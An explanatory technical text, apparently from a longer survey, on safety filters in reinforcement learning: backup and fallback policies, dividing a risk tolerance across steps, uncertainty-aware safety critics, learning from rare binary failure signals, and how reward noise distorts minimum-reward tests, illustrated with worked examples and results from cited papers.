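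The proof fails if the filter looks only a fixed number of steps ahead and requires no safe end region. The tram that coasts towards a fallen tree passes a ten-second check, but after one second of braking under the backup policy, it fails the same check.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) considers controllers that observe images and other measurements instead of the true state, which complicates the argument further. The backup policy has to work from these observations alone, and the planner uses a compressed encoding of them.

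### Why the proof weakens when some risk is allowed

If the filter permits any action with a failure risk of at most 1%, the next state may be worse than the current one, even if no failure has occurred yet.

Take the turbine whose backup commands each have a 1% chance of getting lost. At a fuel level of 0.6 and humming of 4.5, "keep" has a failure risk of 0.03%. If the backup policy takes over and its first command arrives, the risk falls to 0.01%. If the command gets lost, the risk rises to 2%. The average has not changed:

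$$0.99 \times 0.01\% + 0.01 \times 2\% \approx 0.03\%.$$

In the unlucky case, however, the backup policy no longer meets the 1% limit, so there is no guarantee that the filter can always permit the backup policy's action.

The risks also accumulate. The probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*). For 100 steps with a risk of 1% each, this bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The actual probability can also be high. If every permitted action has an independent 1% chance of immediate harm, the probability of harm within 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

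*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts this limitation to keep the calculation manageable. Its filter normally permits an action if some later behaviour keeps the risk over the next $h$ steps below a threshold. It ignores the risk the agent has already taken. If no action meets the threshold, the filter permits those whose risk is close to the lowest available, much as SAILR's relative rule does.

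### Dividing the tolerance between steps

The usual repair, as in *RECREG*, is to set per-step limits that add up to no more than the total tolerance. For a total of 1% over 100 steps, an equal split allows 0.01% per step. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for monitoring the risks of AI systems, splits a total $\delta$ equally over $T$ steps and three components of risk, so each gets $\delta/(3T)$. It notes that an equal split is easy to use but may be inefficient, because some steps may need more of the tolerance than others.

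A total of 1% cannot be divided equally among the steps of a run with no end, but it can be divided into shrinking limits of 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on. The limit is only about 0.001% by the tenth step, so the filter soon switches to the backup policy for almost every risky decision.

The backup policy's risk at the start must count toward the same tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 5% and the backup policy's first action has a 4.9% risk, with no risk after that. The filter rejects the task policy's first proposal, the backup policy acts, and the system survives. The filter then allots the whole 5% to the next step and permits an action with a 4.9% risk. The total risk is $1 - 0.951^2$, or 9.6%. The proof in *RECREG* seems to miss this case. It requires the starting risk and the sum of the step limits each to stay within the tolerance, but it doesn't count harm the backup policy causes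 before the filter first permits a task action. The guarantee holds if the starting risk plus the sum of the step limits stays within the tolerance.

A fixed schedule also wastes any risk budget that a harmless step leaves unused. *ProSh* (2025) instead makes the remaining budget part of the state. The policy divides this budget among its possible next actions, and the average share may not exceed what is left. If an action would need more than the remaining budget, the filter falls back on the action it estimates to be safest. This guarantees a limit on the expected cost, with a small allowance for estimation errors. SOOPER's running total of past costs has a similar purpose.

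Some risks do not grow with the number of steps. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the agent is uncertain about a fixed safety function, which it learns from measurements. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error bars are correct for every state and every step at once. When they are, the worst-case induction covers the whole run, so the total risk is at most $\delta$ however long the run lasts. Random disturbances such as gusts of wind, by contrast, would add new risk at every step.

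### When braking is the wrong backup

Because the first assumption is that the backup policy is safe from the start, whether an action counts as safe depends on which backup policy is chosen. Suppose the car from the earlier braking example, which needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, is travelling at that speed with an obstacle 30 m ahead. Even if it brakes at once, it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. Steering with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² would move it 3 m to the side within 22 m of forward travel. If the next lane is free, a backup policy that steers could avoid the collision.

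If the filter detects the obstacle from far away, the braking backup policy only makes the filter too cautious. It starts braking at 40 m, and the car stays safe. The slow BurnSim controller had the same effect. But if the obstacle falls off a lorry 30 m ahead, the assumption fails mid-run, and a filter that can only brake has no safe action left.

### Checking several fallback policies at once

*Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) lets the filter choose among several manoeuvres. It distinguishes a *backup policy* from a *fallback policy*, although the two terms usually mean the same thing. A backup policy comes with a proof that it can bring the system into a known invariant set. A fallback policy is just a candidate, such as braking or changing lanes, which the filter tests by simulation.

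For each policy $\pi$ in the library, the filter simulates the next $T$ seconds and records the smallest safety margin $h$ on the way, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle:

$$H_T^\pi(x) = \min_{0 \le t \le T} h(x_t).$$

This is the min-reward again, with a margin instead of a reward and a limited horizon. The filter then works as follows:

1. It keeps the policies with a positive margin.
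2. For each of them, it calculates which control inputs would not reduce the margin too quickly. In the simplest version of this rule, a margin of 2 m may shrink by at most 2 m/s, and a margin of 0.5 m by at most 0.5 m/s. A function used in this way is called a *control barrier function*, or CBF.
3. It selects the policy that leaves the largest range of permitted inputs.
4. Within this range, it applies the input closest to the one the task policy proposed.

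The selected fallback policy therefore limits which actions are allowed but does not usually control the car. If no policy passes, the filter runs the one with the largest margin, without a guarantee that it will keep the car safe.

One experiment closely resembles the braking example. A simulated car drives at 10 m/s on a three-lane road, with one or two obstacles on a patch of black ice. The filter learns how slippery the road is only when the car reaches the ice. These are the shares of 100 trials that ended in a collision or left the filter without a valid control input:

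| Fallback policy | Model predictive shielding | Single-policy version of the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 78% | 78% |
| Change to the left lane | 73% | 30% |
| Change to the right lane | 80% | 14% |

The new filter had no failures when its library contained braking, both lane changes and the task policy. An older filter with several backup policies also had none, but it took 494 milliseconds per step, compared with 6 for the new filter.

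Having a library of policies was not enough on its own. A variant that had the same policies but always chose the smallest change to the task policy's input failed in 34% of the trials. The variant also did poorly in a simulated hospital, where a robot had to move into a side room to let stretchers pass. The new filter succeeded in 86% of 100 cases and the variant in 1%. Kim and colleagues suggest that choosing the smallest change delays an evasive manoeuvre until there is too little time or space left.

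More fallback policies also helped. For a simulated drone in a warehouse, the failure rate fell from 8% with 4 flight directions to 0% with 64, while the computing time less than doubled. But a single well-chosen policy can work almost as well. In a different drone task, using a single policy succeeded in 99% of trials, compared with 100% for the full library.

The experiments favour the library because the researchers chose conditions that change after the start and can make the original backup policies invalid. The library also loses the guarantee that backup policies provide, since a fallback policy that is safe for three seconds may lead to a state where none of the policies passes. The induction works again if every policy in the library is a proven backup policy that meets the CBF conditions, and the dynamics and constraints stay fixed, because the policy selected at one step is then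 still available at the next.

### Training an extra backup policy

In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Rabiee and Safari (2025) keep the guarantee and extend it to more states. Their method, RLBUS, starts with hand-designed backup policies, each with a small invariant set, and then trains a neural network as an additional backup policy.

For each backup policy $j$, the filter simulates a takeover from state $x$ and calculates

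$$h_j(x) = \min\left(\min_{0 \le t \le T} h_{\text{safe}}(x_t),\ h_{\text{end}, j}(x_T)\right).$$

The first term is negative if the run violates a constraint, and the second is negative if the run ends outside the correct end region. A state is acceptable if $h_j(x) \ge 0$ for at least one backup policy.

An untrained network does no damage because its simulated takeovers fail the check, so the filter relies on the hand-designed policies. As the network improves, more of its takeovers pass and the agent can explore further. Near an invariant set, RLBUS gradually shifts control from the network to the hand-designed policy for that set, so the network cannot push the system out again.

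Rabiee and Safari tested RLBUS on a simulated pendulum with limited motor torque. One hand-designed policy held the pendulum upright and the other held it horizontal. The reward was highest at about 46° from upright, which lay outside the region the two policies could make safe. After 100 training episodes, RLBUS had enlarged the region to include that angle. The agent received more reward than it did with only the two original policies. Neither version violated a constraint during training, while an agent without a filter did so several times.

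The pendulum has only two state variables, so the result is weak evidence about larger robots. The proof also requires exact knowledge of the dynamics. RLBUS can find a better way out of a difficult state, but it would not help on unexpected ice, because its simulated takeovers would be wrong.

### Handing over in unfamiliar states

The second assumption, that the filter can predict a takeover, is hardest to satisfy where the agent has little experience. PI-SRL, the algorithm in García and Fernández's *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, avoids prediction by checking only whether the current state resembles a known one.

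The agent stores examples of states and the actions it took there. A state $s$ is *known* if the nearest stored state is within a distance $\theta$:

$$\min_i \lVert s - s_i \rVert \le \theta.$$

García and Fernández set $\theta$ to the average distance between successive states when an existing safe controller is running. The algorithm first imitates this controller, which acts whenever the state is unknown. It then looks for improvements by adding random noise to the stored actions in known states. If the noise takes the agent into an unknown state, the controller takes over until the agent reaches a known state. The algorithm learns only from episodes whose return is close to the best so far.

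The amount of noise, $\sigma$, determines how much risk the agent takes. In a simulated parking task, $\sigma = 0.0009$ caused no collisions but improved the controller only slightly. With $\sigma = 0.09$, the agent found a shorter route and earned the most reward, but had an average of 79 collisions in 500 trials. More noise increased collisions and reduced the reward. On a helicopter that had to hover in wind, $\sigma = 0.0009$ again caused no crashes, while $\sigma = 0.009$ more than halved the total penalty but caused some crashes.

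These failures are possible because PI-SRL checks the state before it acts but never checks the noisy action, so an action in a known state can lead directly to a collision. The controller must also cope with states outside its usual range, where García and Fernández require it only to be safer than random exploration.

Familiar states can also become dangerous if the results of the stored actions change. In another version of the parking task, the researchers tripled the steering noise and set $\sigma$ to zero. The stored policy had caused no collisions under the original noise, but now it repeatedly drove the car into the wall.

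### A critic that reports its own uncertainty

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, make a similar check for each state-action pair. Their safety critic predicts the discounted failure risk and also how much evidence it has for that prediction. The backup policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high:

$$\hat Q_{\text{risk}}(s, a) \ge \tau_{\text{risk}} \quad \text{or} \quad \sigma^2_{\text{epi}}(s, a) \ge \tau_{\text{epi}}.$$

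The network outputs three numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\nu$, from which the filter calculates the uncertainty:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}.$$

$\nu$ measures the strength of the evidence, so ten times as much evidence cuts the uncertainty to a tenth if the other numbers stay the same. Training penalizes the network when it outputs strong evidence for a prediction that is far off. SOOPER, by contrast, adds its uncertainty penalty to the predicted cost, so it needs only one limit.

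Shithil and Liu train the backup policy in advance on recordings of people steering the robot away from failures, since experimenting near a failure could damage the robot. The table shows the average number of unsafe events per training run. In the first task, a simulated robot removes the middle block from a stack, and in the second, it places a nut on a peg. A real robot plugs in the USB connector.

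| Task | No filter | Ordinary risk critic | SEVI, risk only | SEVI, risk and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a block | 270 | 220 | 234 | 154 |
| Place a nut | 450 | 358 | 360 | 310 |
| Insert a USB connector | 56 | 35 | 32 | 15 |

All three filters used the same backup policy. Without the uncertainty check, SEVI was no better overall than the ordinary critic, so the improvement seems to come from that check. Filtering by uncertainty alone did worse than filtering by risk alone, because an action can be both familiar and dangerous. The full filter also raised the final success rate on the USB task from 68% with the ordinary critic to 83%.

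SEVI does not guarantee safety. When the researchers added distracting objects or rearranged the cables in the USB task, the critic detected 57% of the runs that later failed, compared with 82% under the original conditions. It gave false alarms in 9% of the successful runs.

### Confident predictions that are wrong

A critic's uncertainty helps only if it rises when the critic is wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows that it does not always do so in filters based on a *world model*, a network that predicts the robot's future observations.

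A world model was trained on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, and then a slippery area was added where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. One existing filter, UNISafe, trains several predictors and treats a state as unsafe if they disagree. The predictors kept agreeing until the car crashed because they had all learned the old speed. Another filter, ACoFi, checks whether its safety values are consistent with one another. These values stayed consistent because they all came from the same wrong model.

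Cao and Bansal measure the error directly. After each step, their filter compares the predicted encoding of the state, $\hat z_t$, with the encoding $z_t$ that it infers from the new observation:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert.$$

It uses the recent errors to set a radius $q$, which grows when too many errors exceed it. The filter then evaluates the next state by the lowest safety value $V$ within this radius of the prediction:

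$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1} \rVert \le q} V(z).$$

An upper limit on $q$ keeps the filter from accounting for states that are too unlikely. In the slippery area, the error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers made the world model's timing wrong or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures. But it often stalled, because it handed control to its backup policy in unfamiliar states and that policy could not bring the arm back to familiar ones. The new filter had more failures than UNISafe but completed the task most often.

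The researchers also made 480 runs with a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded movements, half of which would have missed the bin without a filter. When a recorded movement suddenly jerked the dustpan, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many of the failures. When the world model received images that were ten steps old, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. UNISafe may not have reacted to the old images because they looked normal.

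Because the filter relies on measured error, it can become more cautious only after a prediction has been wrong. If the first wrong prediction results in a collision, the added caution comes too late. The paper's theorem does not rule this out, since it limits only how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the simulated arm, it guarantees with 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 47% of the steps of a 100-step run. This guarantee also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may no longer be true once the backup policy starts to intervene.

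## Sparse rewards and rare failures

A filter can learn to predict harm only if harm shows up in its data. With some reward schemes it never does, because a failure gets the same reward as an ordinary step, so more data will not help. In other systems a signal marks every failure, but failures are so rare that the filter has almost none to learn from.

### When only success earns reward

Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, the standard version of the grid world with holes in the ice, gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, including a fall into a hole. Both events end the run. If the ice is not slippery and the backup policy takes over after an action, there are four possible outcomes:

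| What happens | Lowest reward | Cost, if a fall costs 1 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent falls into a hole | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The backup policy waits safely and never reaches the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The backup policy walks to the goal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The action itself reaches the goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The min-reward is 0 in the first three rows, so no threshold $\tau$ separates the fall into a hole from the two harmless outcomes below it. If $\tau$ is 0 or lower, every action passes the test, including a step into a hole. If $\tau$ is between 0 and 1, only the last step onto the goal passes.

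A one-step reward threshold fails in the same way, because the step into the hole gives the same reward as an ordinary step. The four grades of Hans and colleagues, which build on the same threshold, also fail. At $\tau = 0$ every square of the lake counts as safe, and at $\tau = 0.5$ every square more than one step from the goal counts as supercritical.

A separate cost signal fixes this, since it is 1 in the first row and 0 in the others. When failure ends the run, the signal takes almost no extra work to obtain. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) trains simulated robots to reach goals with only this one bit of information about failure. It corrects an error in contrastive reinforcement learning, which scores an action by the states that recorded runs reached later. Suppose two actions lead to the goal equally fast, but one causes an immediate crash half the time. They get the same score, because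 only the futures that took place are counted. The correction multiplies the estimate by the share of the future that survives, which halves the value of the risky action. This improved survival and goal-reaching in navigation and walking tasks, but it does not cover harm that lets the run continue.

A cost signal does not distinguish waiting from reaching the goal. This is acceptable in a filter, because the task policy is responsible for progress, but it matters if training also minimises the cost. In the experiments in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some competing methods kept their costs low by staying in safe regions and never finishing the task.

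The backup policy's total reward could also replace the min-reward, and it requires no failure labels. But a fall and a safe wait both score 0, so it works only if the backup policy heads for the goal, and many backup policies retreat and wait instead. Discounting can also make a slow but certain arrival score lower than a fast but risky one, as it can with the safe-arrival value.

Without a discount, the expected total reward equals the probability of reaching the goal, and the risk of failure is at most 1 minus that probability. A filter that requires an expected total of at least 0.95 therefore keeps the backup policy's risk at or below 5%, but it also rejects every action after which the backup policy would only wait.

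### How many labels one failure gives

If a cost signal marks every failure but failures are rare, it matters how many state-action pairs the agent can label after each one.

Suppose the task policy takes an action, the backup policy takes over for 20 steps, and harm occurs on the last step. A one-step test labels only the last of these 21 actions as unsafe. A test based on the backup policy labels all 21 as unsafe, because after each one the backup policy was in control and harm followed. The label on the task policy's action is the most useful, since the filter could have blocked that action.

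The same failure gives much less information about the best possible policy, which might have avoided the harm. The barrier-learning algorithm of Castellano, Min and colleagues can mark the last state-action pair at once. It can mark the pair before that only after every action in the final state has caused damage or led to a state where every action is already marked. With three actions, marking this earlier pair takes at least two more failures.

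The 21 labels still come from a single event. Each is exact if the system is deterministic. Otherwise, they show that the backup policy can fail after these actions, but they are little help in estimating how often it does.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) also takes labels from whole runs. Its critic predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay up over a fixed number of future steps. With a window of 10 steps, for example, one fall would label the 10 states before it. The method trains several critics and relies on the more pessimistic estimates. The resulting filter reduced catastrophic failures under pushes, noisy actions and changes of terrain, while returns stayed competitive. The long look-ahead of λ-Reachability has a similar benefit, because it passes information about a fall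 back over many steps at once.

A policy produces fewer failures as it becomes safer, and better labelling can't help when there are no failures to label. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* points out that this makes it hard to learn a useful signal for staying safe. Recovery RL avoids the shortage by starting with examples of violations that researchers caused on purpose.

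### What a clean record proves

If each run fails with probability $p$, the probability of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.1%, an engineer needs so many clean runs that a risk of 0.1% would produce such a record at most 5% of the time:

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1 - 0.95)}{\log(1 - 0.001)} \approx 2{,}995.$$

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this formula to decide how many times to repeat an action in order to see its rare results. If a result has a probability of 10%, 22 repeats give a 90% chance of seeing it. Dividing 3 by the number of runs, if none failed, gives an approximate upper bound on the risk of failure at 95% confidence. So 300 runs without a failure put the risk below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1%. If one run fails, the 0.1% bound requires about 4,700 runs in total.

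On a plant whose controller acts every three minutes, a 20-step takeover lasts an hour. Running three thousand takeovers would take more than four months, with no time left for normal operation, and would establish the risk for only one state-action pair.

To be comparable, the runs must also take the same action in the same state and then follow the same continuation policy. A fixed backup policy makes this easier because old takeovers remain valid evidence. If the continuation policy is a task policy that is still learning, the early runs came from a version that has since changed. With continuous states, exactly the same state hardly ever recurs, so a safety critic has to pool similar states, and the simple calculation no longer gives a guarantee.

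In a random system, no number of clean runs can prove that an action passes a worst-case test, because an action with a one-in-a-million chance of failure can easily produce 3,000 clean runs. If the system is deterministic, one clean run is enough for a given state-action pair, as long as the run ends in a region the backup policy never leaves.

### Signals that change before the failure

A binary failure signal stays at 0 until the failure happens, while a graded margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, falls beforehand. If one car stops 5 m short of a pedestrian and another stops 40 m short, the binary signal is 0 for both, but the margins of 5 m and 40 m distinguish the near miss from the safer stop.

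Someone, usually an engineer, has to supply that margin. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses a different hand-written formula for each task. In one, the margin depends on a chosen clearance and the robot's laser-measured distance to the nearest dangerous object. In another, it depends on the distance to the walls. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues also needs a measured quantity and a limit. The engineer must know in advance what is dangerous and have a sensor that can measure it.

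Some kinds of harm have no obvious measure of distance. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) use a robot arm that must lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A person can easily label a camera image "spilled" or "not spilled", but would struggle to say how close the robot is to a spill. Engineers therefore train a classifier on these labels and use its output as the margin. But this output jumps at the boundary and is almost flat elsewhere, so it does little to help a filter compare two actions before the last moment.

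Nakamura and colleagues prove a limit on how steep the safety value can be. Let $L_\ell$ be the steepest slope of the margin, $L_V$ that of the discounted safety value, and $L_f$ the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states. If $\gamma L_f < 1$, then

$$L_V \le L_\ell \cdot \max\left(1,\ \frac{1 - \gamma}{1 - \gamma L_f}\right).$$

For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L_f = 1.05$, the value is at most 1.8 times as steep as the margin. A smooth margin therefore guarantees a reasonably smooth value. The evidence against ordinary classifiers comes from the experiments, because the theorem does not prove that a steep margin always gives a steep value.

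Their remedy needs no extra labels. They train the network to score safe states above failed ones, and penalise it when its slope along the straight line between a safe and a failed state differs from a chosen value. In a simulated driving task, this reduced the largest jump in the margin between consecutive steps from 1.2 to 0.17, and classification was as accurate as before.

On the real robot, they compared a filter that switches to the backup policy with filters that make the smallest acceptable change to the task policy's action. Each row covers 60 trials:

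| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted the bag safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the backup policy, smooth margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smallest change, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smallest change, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, so the ordinary classifier was good enough for safety here. The smooth margin helped the robot finish the job, but only when combined with the smallest-change filter. The method makes better use of failures, but its training data still had to contain some spills.

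An agent can also learn a graded signal from its own history. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trains a model to predict how many steps separate a state from the nearest failure, and gives this prediction to the policy as an extra input. This is meant to reduce excessive caution. Early experiences have a lasting influence on a policy, so heavy penalties for the first few failures can stop it from exploring areas that are mostly safe.

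*COP-Q* (2026) trains several safety critics and uses how their estimates vary together. When a graded safety signal was replaced with a binary one that recorded only whether a simulated robot was still healthy, the critics gave almost identical estimates, which can make this calculation unstable. COP-Q then lost its safety advantage over a simpler method, and training became erratic for a hopping robot and a humanoid.

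### A critic for yes-or-no labels

Other researchers design the critic around the binary signal from the start. Castellano and colleagues' 2024 critic labels a state-action pair unsafe if the state is already a failure or if every action in the next state is unsafe. The false solution that labels every pair unsafe also satisfies this rule, even if no failure ever occurs, because every action in the next state is then labeled unsafe too.

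One pair known to be safe breaks this circularity. Suppose a robot moves along a row of four squares, and the engineer knows that it can stay on square 4 forever and labels staying there safe. The rule then requires the same label for the move from square 3 to square 4, then for the move from 2 to 3, and so on. In general, every exact solution that accepts the known safe state also accepts every state from which the system can reach it without a failure. Such a solution may still reject a separate safe region from which the system cannot reach the known state.

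The training algorithm uses this as follows:

1. It trains a neural network to label the known safe pairs as safe.
2. It runs ten episodes, choosing at random among the actions that the network currently labels as safe.
3. It calculates a label for each recorded transition by applying the rule, and adds the pairs that come out as unsafe to the training data.
4. It trains the network until every label in the data is correct, recalculates the labels, and repeats this until network and labels agree.

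A network that classified every pair as unsafe would get the known safe pairs wrong, so it could not pass the fourth step. This check covers only the pairs in the data, so the network can still classify other safe pairs as unsafe or unsafe pairs as safe.

Castellano and colleagues tested the binary critic on a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal. They compared it with the discounted critic of Fisac and colleagues, which received a graded margin, the angle left before the pendulum reaches the horizontal. Over five training runs, the binary critic had significantly fewer failures. After training, it was almost perfectly safe and still allowed a wide range of actions. The graded critic reached perfect safety only with strict thresholds, which allowed fewer actions.

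This result is surprising, since the graded signal contains more information. But the two critics also differed in discount, training method, exploration method and access to known safe pairs. Any of these differences could explain the result, so the experiment does not show that binary signals are better.

No published experiment seems to run the min-reward, failure-risk and recoverability tests on the same sparse-reward tasks. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) compares a worst-case test with the probability of reaching a target safely. On a problem with one state variable, it shows how much more cautious the worst-case test is when it ignores how likely each disturbance is. That comparison concerns random disturbances, not sparse rewards, so the case against the min-reward on Frozen Lake rests only on how the min-reward is defined.

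### How false alarms block exploration

When the only reward is far away, an overly cautious critic can keep the agent from reaching it by flagging safe actions as unsafe. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) studied this problem in three grid worlds of the same size, crossed by one, two or three streams of lava. The agent could turn left, turn right or move forward. It earned a reward only at the goal in the opposite corner, and stepping into lava ended the run.

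They began with an existing safety critic by Karimpanal and colleagues, which combines what agents have learned on related grids. It treats an action as unsafe if its value is below the average for that state. Unless all the values are equal, at least one action is below average, and the critic flags it as unsafe. If the three actions have values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the average is 0.87, so the critic flags the third even if there is no lava nearby.

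The filter replaced a flagged action 95% of the time. If it wrongly flagged the move forward, that move went through only once in every 20 proposals on average, and the agent turned instead each time it was refused. An agent rewarded at every step might still learn that making progress increases its reward. Here rewards were sparse, and the agent stayed near its starting corner and earned no reward on any of the three grids. It had few violations, which would also be true of an agent that never moved.

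The remedy is to check the state before the action. Doan and colleagues train a network to convert each image of the grid into a code of 50 numbers, so that states next to lava have codes close together and far from those of other states. While it explores, the agent stores the codes of up to 100 states in which it came to harm. At each step, it compares the current state's code with ten of the stored codes. If the average distance is below 2.5, the old critic checks the proposed action; otherwise, the agent may take any action.

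With this change, the agent reached the goal. It earned more reward than the four other methods on the grids with one and three streams, although its results varied a lot between runs on the grids with two and three streams. It entered lava more often than the overcautious agent but much less often than agents without a filter. The evidence is thin, with 200,000 training steps and three runs per method. The change also depends on past failures, because the list of dangerous states is empty until the agent has had some.

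### Paying a policy to fall back

Frozen Lake's reward scheme also affects what the task policy learns. If a fall and a safe wait both earn 0, an agent that will probably miss the goal loses nothing by risking a fall. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a language model that played Minesweeper. When only a completed board earned a reward, the model hit mines much more often in the second half of the game.

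An obvious response is to reward the policy for falling back, which means choosing a safe outcome such as stopping or reporting that it has no answer. The reward is 1 for success, $c$ for falling back, and 0 for an error. In theory, the policy should then attempt the task whenever its chance of success is above $c$. A single policy learns both to attempt the task and to fall back, so there is no separate backup policy.

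They tested this in a maze with a goal and a safe square that was much easier to reach. Hitting a wall or running out of time was an error. They used RLOO, a common training algorithm that makes choices more likely if they earned more than the average attempt. The outcome depended heavily on the reward for reaching the safe square:

| Reward for falling back | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|
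| 0.1 | never falls back, and makes many errors |
| 0.2 | usually falls back, succeeds sometimes, and stops improving early |
| 0.3 or more | always falls back |

At the start of training, the policy solved about one maze in five, so attempting a maze earned about 0.2 on average, while falling back earned a sure 0.3. Falling back was therefore the better choice, even though every maze had a solution and a skilled policy could have earned close to 1. Once the policy fell back almost every time, it had no successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks in proportion to the combined probability of the other outcomes. Adding a bonus for varied behaviour did not help.

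Online tuning keeps the reward for falling back below the policy's current success rate:

$$c_t = \alpha\, \hat p_{S,t}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

where $\hat p_{S,t}$ is the measured success rate at step $t$. An unskilled policy then earns little by giving up, and the payment rises as it improves. In the maze, this produced useful policies that sometimes fell back and sometimes reached the goal.

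Tuning the reward online prevented the policy from always falling back in the maze. On mathematics problems, where falling back meant answering "I don't know", both models ended up almost never doing it. The model with 1.7 billion parameters had almost stopped by step 260 of 1,500. The model with 4 billion parameters fell back on about 30% of problems for a while, then abruptly stopped around step 850. By the end of training, it was wrong on about 57% of its attempts.

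Arora and colleagues change the training objective instead. Their method, GracefulRL, maximises

$$(1 - c) \log p_S + c \log(1 - p_E),$$

where $p_S$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success and error. The logarithm makes a rare success count for more. Suppose a policy falls back 98% of the time, and succeeds and fails 1% of the time each. In a simple model with one adjustable score per outcome and $c = 0.3$, the push towards success is about 100 times stronger than under the ordinary objective.

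Rare successes still have to occur during training. If the success rate is 1%, a batch of 16 attempts contains no success 85% of the time, and a batch of 64 contains none 53% of the time. In the maze with $c = 0.8$, GracefulRL also ended up always falling back with 16 or 32 attempts per maze, but still succeeded sometimes with 64.

On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the larger model's error rate fell from 79.1% with the most optimistic instructions to 8.9% with the most cautious ones, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. In Minesweeper, GracefulRL with $c = 0.5$ had a success rate of 77% and an error rate of 6%, compared with 67% and 17% for a model that earned nothing for stopping safely. With the same reward for stopping safely, RLOO had no errors and no successes. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely led the model to board positions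 where it could finish the game more easily. But the model learned this by hitting mines, so training on a machine that mistakes can damage would still need a simulator or a filter.

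## Noisy rewards and random outcomes

Rewards vary by chance, so a filter can misclassify an action even with plenty of reward data. Tests based on the lowest reward are the most affected, because a single bad reading can change the result.

### Noise in rewards, observations and transitions

Suppose the toy turbine runs quietly at a fuel level of 0.5 and humming of 0.1, and earns a reward of 1 at every step. Chance can enter in three places:

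- *Reward noise*: a faulty meter records a reward of −1.2. The turbine is fine, and its next state is the same as it would have been.
- *Observation noise*: the humming rises to 5, but the sensor still shows 0.1. The agent may raise the fuel when it should cut it, so the error can lead to real damage.
- *Random transitions*: a command to cut the fuel gets lost. The turbine ends up in a different state, and any damage is real.

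Averaging repeated readings removes reward noise, but averaging over random transitions can hide real damage. When observations are noisy, the safety test needs to allow for every state the system might be in. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield includes sensor errors in its predictions, and *TCRL* (2026) trains a critic to estimate the highest total cost that a bounded observation error could cause.

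The 2008 definitions cannot separate safe actions from fatal ones if reward noise has no lower limit. Hans and colleagues call an action fatal if it leads to a reward below $\tau$ with positive probability. Under normally distributed noise, every transition has some chance of such a reward, so every action is fatal and every state is supercritical. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the quiet turbine's chance of a recorded reward below −1 is about $3 \times 10^{-89}$ per step, yet its actions get the same label as actions that are certain to cause damage. BurnSim has no randomness, so the problem did not arise in the 2008 experiments.

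Bounded noise is easier to handle. If the error never exceeds 0.3, a recorded reward below −1.3 means that the true reward is below −1. Moving the threshold to −1.3 therefore prevents all false alarms, but a true reward as low as −1.6 can then go undetected.

### What noise does to a minimum

Now suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and independent at each step. The quiet turbine's true reward is two standard deviations above $\tau$, so a single reading falls below $\tau$ 2.3% of the time. If a backup policy holds the fuel at 0.5 for 100 steps, the probability of at least one such reading is

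$$1 - (1 - 0.0228)^{100} \approx 0.90.$$

A min-reward test would therefore reject a harmless action nine times in ten. The false alarm rate depends heavily on how far the true rewards are above the threshold and how long the run lasts:

| True reward above $\tau$ | One step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 13% | 74% |
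| 4 standard deviations | 0.003% | 0.3% | 3% |

The lowest of 100 standard normal draws is about −2.5 on average. The quiet turbine's recorded min-reward over 100 steps therefore averages 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, although its true min-reward is 1.

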